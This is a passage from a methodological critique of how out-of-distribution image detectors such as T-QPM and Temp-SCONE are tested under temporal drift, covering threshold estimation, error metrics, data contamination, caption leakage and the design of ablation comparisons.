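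The tested version estimates π by comparing new scores with old calibration scores instead of using a fixed limit. If there were no drift and no unknown objects, half of the new images would score above the old median. If only 45% do, the estimate is 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 10%, plus a margin for sampling error. Drift that lowers ID scores raises this estimate, so the detector flags fewer images and false rejection stays low. Unknown objects that score like typical known ones lower the estimate, so it is safe only if drift raises it by more than they lower it. This can't be checked without labels.

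Balachandran tested the method on image, text and document features with a false-rejection target of 10%. Where drift was substantial and at most 10% of inputs were unknown, the method's false-rejection rate averaged 4.2%. A threshold set on the training data averaged 19.4% across all settings. In the median case, the method caught 67% as many unknown inputs as a threshold set with the true labels. However, the drift in these tests was the difference between training and test data, not a change over years.

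Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because unlabelled images can't settle whether low scores come from changed known objects or from unknown ones. Balachandran calculates how much. If a threshold keeps false rejection at or below α when all the objects are known, it can catch at most

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the unknown objects when a share π of the objects are unknown and the scores look exactly the same. With a target of 10%, the limit is 92% when unknown objects make up 1% of the stream, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. A threshold set with correct labels could catch all of them.

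## How should a detector be tested when known classes change?

A useful test calibrates the detector on photographs taken up to a certain date, then runs it on later ones. It reports how often the detector flags known objects as unknown and how often it misses unknown objects, both at the threshold it would use in practice. The unknown pictures should differ from the known ones only in what they show. The test also has to compare detectors that differ in one update at a time, to find out which update helps. The experiments with T-QPM and Temp-SCONE meet few of these conditions, so their results don't show how well a detector performs on photographs from cameras that appeared after its last update.

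### Later periods, not the same one

E(s, t) is the error in period t of a detector that last used data from period s. Ten periods give ten errors with s = t and 45 with t later than s. Naiknaware and Sekeh report only the first ten, because they test each period's detector on photographs from the same period. Naiknaware and colleagues also evaluate Temp-SCONE after training it on each period, and describe no test on a later one. In a same-period test, if a new camera design appears in the pictures, the detector has probably just been given labelled examples of it.

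Testing a detector on images from the same period as its training data shows how well it works right after an update. An operator also needs to know how quickly it gets worse before the next update. On CLEAR, classifiers lost accuracy as soon as they were tested on images from the following time period. Splitting a single period at random can also put pictures from the same photo album in both the training and test sets, which makes the test even easier.

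Averaging E(t − h, t) over t for each delay h condenses the 45 cases into a short summary. A delay of zero is the same-period test, and a delay of one describes an operator whose labels arrive one period late. Longer delays cover fewer pairs, with test periods late in the sequence, so each result needs to be compared with E(t, t) for the same test period.

Test data should not influence the design either. The unknown pictures in Temp-SCONE's training mixture come from the same collection as those in its test, so it is trained on the kind of picture it must reject. T-QPM is trained without unknown pictures. But Naiknaware and Sekeh show how AUROC depends on the constant γ_cap using 100-class CLEAR with COCO, a pairing also used in their main results, and they mention no separate data for choosing the constant. Someone following the protocol would choose such settings on the early periods and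 a different set of unknown objects.

### What FPR95 and AUROC leave out

FPR95 and AUROC do not depend on the threshold in use, so adding the same number to every score in a period changes neither. If all of T-QPM's scores fell by 0.5 between the first period and the last, both figures would stay the same, but a detector that kept its original threshold would reject far more cameras, as in the earlier invented example.

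The omission matters for T-QPM, which keeps its threshold from period 0 throughout, because Naiknaware and Sekeh report no error rate at that threshold.

FPR95 understates how many unknown objects T-QPM misses, even in period 0. It assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, but T-QPM aims to accept 99%, and accepting more known objects means missing more unknown ones. On the 100-class CLEAR with COCO as the unknown pictures, T-QPM starts with an FPR95 of 13.6% and an AUROC of 0.974. Normal distributions with equal spreads reproduce both figures almost exactly, and under them a threshold with 99% coverage would miss about 34% of the unknown pictures. The tails of the real scores could change this estimate a good deal, but 13.6% is much too optimistic as a miss rate in use.

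Two more rates per period would fill the gap. With δ_t as the threshold in use in period t:

R_t = share of ID images from period t that score below δ_t

M_t = share of OOD images in period t that score at or above δ_t

R_t is the rate at which the detector rejects known objects as unknown at time t, and M_t is the rate at which it accepts unknown objects as known. The differences R_t − R_0 and M_t − M_0 measure how much these rates have changed since calibration. FPR95 and AUROC are still useful alongside them. If R_t rises while FPR95 holds steady, the threshold is out of date and moving it will help. If both rise, the detector has become worse at separating known objects from unknown ones.

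How much a detector appears to worsen over time depends on which period is used as the baseline. Naiknaware and Sekeh conclude that T-QPM gets worse more slowly than DPM. Against COCO, AUROC fell less for T-QPM over the ten periods (0.018, compared with 0.035 for DPM), but FPR95 rose slightly more (6.9 points, compared with 6.2). Their paper's main comparison of the two detectors starts at the third period, when T-QPM's FPR95 had already risen to 17.4%. From there to the ninth period, it rose by 3.1 points, compared with 5.2 for DPM. A full series with the first period as its baseline would avoid leaving out the earlier rise.

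The test also needs error bars that reflect the choice of photographs. Accuracy on the 10-class CLEAR changes in steps of about 0.2 points, which suggests roughly 500 test photographs per period, or about 50 per class. If so, the measured false rejection rate is only as precise as in the earlier example with 500 labelled images. Naiknaware and Sekeh average three runs with different random seeds, but every run uses the same photographs, so the variation between runs captures little of this uncertainty. Resampling the test photographs, by photographer where the archive names one, would measure it.

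Publishing the detector's score for every test image would let others compute all these figures and catch errors. In T-QPM's results on CORe50, all ten FPR95 values (two methods, five unknown collections) are identical in the eighth and ninth sessions although every AUROC changes, probably because somebody copied a row by mistake.

### An outdated detector or a harder period?

Errors can rise because the detector is old or because the new pictures are harder for any detector. Iovine and colleagues separate the two for classifiers with the accuracy ratio described earlier. With A(t, τ) as the accuracy in period τ of a model trained in period t, it is

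g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

capped at 1. From this ratio they derive the *Stability Horizon*, the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) stays at or above a chosen level. Their *Temporal Adaptation Score* divides an old model's average accuracy over the next n periods by the average accuracy of models trained on those periods.

Dividing an old model's score by an up-to-date model's score matters most when the test periods differ in difficulty, as the Yearbook portraits did around 1970. But the ratio that guessing would produce depends on the task. Each portrait has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, which is about 58% of the 86% that an up-to-date model reached. The old model's ratio was 90%, but it kept only about 75% of the up-to-date model's gain over guessing. AUROC needs the same correction because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

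The *Drift Horizon* is less suitable. It adds up how far accuracy has moved from its starting value and reports the first period in which the total exceeds a limit. Because it doesn't divide by an up-to-date model's accuracy, a harder period can push the total over the limit. An easier period can too, since rises count as well as falls. On the satellite images, six methods had average horizons of 6.0 to 6.7 years, which Iovine and colleagues interpreted as a common limit on adaptation. However, they observed only six later years and recorded a seven whenever the total stayed under the limit. This happened for eight of the ten starting years with the network that was updated yearly. The methods probably agree mostly because horizons were capped at seven years.

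For a detector, a difference works better than a ratio, since a miss rate close to zero makes ratios unstable:

age effect = M(s, t) − M(t, t)

The old detector and one refreshed with labels from period t should have the same coverage on that period. Suppose the old detector misses 9% of unknown objects in period 0 and 20% in period 9, while the refreshed one misses 17% in period 9. Three of the 11 extra percentage points come from the old detector's age. The other eight would remain after an update, perhaps because new cameras look more like unknown gadgets.

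This difference should be allowed to go negative, because a refreshed prototype can separate known from unknown objects less well than an old one, as in the earlier example where the camera prototype became flatter. Capping the result, as Iovine and colleagues do with g, would hide such a case.

### Known classes among the unknown pictures

COCO is a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object, and several of these are known classes in the collections that T-QPM uses:

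| Collection | Known class | COCO label |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Bus | Bus |
| CLEAR | Computer | Laptop |
| CLEAR | Baseball | Baseball bat, baseball glove |
| CORe50 | Mobile phone | Cell phone |
| CORe50 | Cup | Cup |
| CORe50 | Scissors | Scissors |
| CORe50 | Remote control | Remote |

Cameras, dresses and sweaters also appear in COCO's photographs, though COCO has no separate labels for them. T-QPM's tests also take unknown images from ImageNet-1k, which has classes for school buses, laptops and reflex cameras. Naiknaware and Sekeh don't describe removing such pictures, and neither do Naiknaware and colleagues for Places365, which has the same problem.

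If a share ω of the supposedly unknown pictures show known classes, and the detector accepts a share C of those, then

measured miss rate = (1 − ω) · true miss rate + ω · C

With ω = 3% and C = 95%, a perfect detector would appear to miss 2.85%, but T-QPM's figure on the 10-class CLEAR with COCO is 0.9% in the first period. If 3% of the COCO pictures did show buses, laptops or baseball, T-QPM must have rejected at least 70% of them. There are three plausible explanations. The experimenters may have removed the overlapping pictures without mentioning it. The buses in COCO may be small and surrounded by other things, while CLEAR's pictures fit their class phrase closely. Or T-QPM may be distinguishing the two collections regardless of which objects the pictures show. Counting how many COCO pictures with a bus label T-QPM accepts would help to decide between these explanations.

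Removing pictures by label helps but misses unlabelled cameras, so someone has to check the remaining pictures, as was done for ImageNet-OOD. A better design avoids outside collections. One could train on 70 of VCT-107's classes and treat the other 37 as unknown, then repeat this with different splits. Known and unknown pictures would then come from the same site and years and differ only in subject. Any change in phone cameras or photo filters would affect both, as it does in use. CLEAR's background class also offers unknown pictures with dates, provided the detector hasn't learned "background" as a known class.

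### Captions that reveal the collection

T-QPM scores a caption along with each picture, which gives a detector another way to tell collections apart. People wrote COCO's short captions specifically to describe its pictures, while the captions in CC12M, another of the unknown collections, come from web pages. Naiknaware and Sekeh don't say where the captions for CLEAR's pictures come from. If their style differs, a detector can use it to guess which collection a picture belongs to without learning anything about cameras.

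Without its caption score, which measures how well the caption matches the class phrases, T-QPM loses its lead over DPM. On the 100-class CLEAR with COCO, T-QPM's AUROC is 0.963 when the score's weight, γ_cap, is 0.10 and 0.864 when it is zero. DPM, which uses no captions, scores between 0.848 and 0.883 on the same collections, depending on the period. The comparison is a little unfair to T-QPM, because its other weights were tuned with the caption score present, but the new prototypes can explain little of the lead.

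The simplest form of leakage would occur if only the unknown pictures had captions and the code skipped the caption scores for CLEAR's pictures. Only unknown pictures would then lose points, and AUROC would keep rising as γ_cap grew, assuming that captions match the phrases positively, as they normally do. The reported results don't fit this explanation, because AUROC falls to 0.898 at γ_cap = 0.5. Leakage through a difference in style remains possible.

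Three controls would test for it:

- Score the captions alone and ignore the pictures. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the captions already separate the two sets.
- Write all captions in the same way, for example by running one captioning model on known and unknown pictures alike. If T-QPM's advantage shrinks, it came from differences between the original captions.
- Exchange captions at random within each collection, so that a picture of a camera gets the caption of some other CLEAR picture. T-QPM adds a picture part and a caption part, so the exchange leaves the average gap between known and unknown scores exactly as it was. If AUROC also stays put, the gain owes nothing to comparing a picture with its own caption.

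### A backbone trained on the future

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, almost seven years after CLEAR's last bucket ends. A detector that uses CLIP but supposedly stops learning in 2007 therefore relies on a network that was probably trained on many pictures of cameras from 2014. OpenAI's model card for CLIP also lists YFCC100M, the Flickr archive from which Lin and colleagues drew CLEAR, among its training sources. CLIP may therefore have learned from some of the test photographs and their captions.

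A comparison between T-QPM and DPM is still reasonably fair, because both use the same CLIP networks. But the measured harm from drift does not fairly reflect the harm in use, because a frozen detector in the test has more information about later designs than any frozen detector could have in use. For the same reason, the test probably understates the value of updating. The problem affects Temp-SCONE's convolutional network less, since its training starts with pictures from the first period.

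There are two ways around the problem. One is to use a network whose training data all predate the test, such as the one Lin and colleagues trained on unlabelled photographs from before April 2007. It will be weaker than CLIP, but the test photographs will be newer than any it was trained on. The other is to keep CLIP and collect photographs taken after 2021, which costs more but gives results more relevant to detectors now in use. These photographs need capture dates, not just upload dates.

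### Comparisons that isolate a cause

T-QPM differs from DPM in its captions, trained weights and refreshed prototypes, and no published run freezes only T-QPM's prototypes. The comparisons below change one thing at a time. Every detector that updates gets the same labelled pictures, and all detectors are tested on the same later pictures.

| Comparison | What recent labels update | What it would show |
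|---|---|---|
| Everything frozen | Nothing | The harm drift does without a remedy |
| Threshold only | Threshold | How much false rejection comes from a stale threshold, and what the correction costs in missed OOD |
| Reference only | Prototypes | Whether new prototypes restore separation, and whether the old threshold suits the new scores |
| Reference and threshold | Both | What the two remedies achieve together |
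| Full retraining | Network, prototypes and threshold | How much the cheaper updates leave to be gained |
| Pictures mixed across periods | Prototypes and threshold | Whether updating helps even without drift |
| Periods in random order | Prototypes and threshold | Whether the remedy needs gradual change |
| Only OOD pictures change | Nothing | How much of the trend comes from the unknown objects |

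T-QPM's weights β and η should stay at their first-period values in all the partial updates, because retraining them would introduce another change. Full retraining must use the same labels as the other detectors, because otherwise the comparison would measure the effect of the extra labels.

FPR95 and AUROC are the same for detectors that differ only in their threshold, because changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. "Everything frozen" therefore has the same figures as "threshold only", and "reference only" has the same figures as "reference and threshold". The difference within each pair appears only in R_t and M_t, and it could be large, since a new prototype raised even the unknown gadget's score in the earlier example.

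Shuffling individual pictures across periods gives every period the same mix of old and new designs, which removes the drift. If refreshed prototypes still beat frozen ones by as much as before, their advantage came from something other than tracking drift, such as better estimates from additional pictures. Shuffling the order of whole periods keeps the look of each period intact but makes the changes between consecutive periods larger. Prototypes from the current period should still work as well as before, while those from the preceding period in the shuffled order should do worse.

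In the last comparison, the known pictures all come from period 0, while the unknown ones change from period to period. Any trend in the errors then comes from the unknown objects. The reverse comparison is just as useful, with a fixed set of unknown pictures and only the known classes changing. T-QPM's tests come close to this because the unknown collections are undated, but the code opens a new stream of pictures from some of them in every period, so the sample may vary. With dated unknown pictures, such as the held-out classes of VCT-107, an experimenter can run both comparisons and then let the known and unknown pictures change together. If the combined decline is much smaller than the sum of the two separate declines, the known and unknown pictures have probably shifted in the same direction, and a new threshold may reverse most of the decline.
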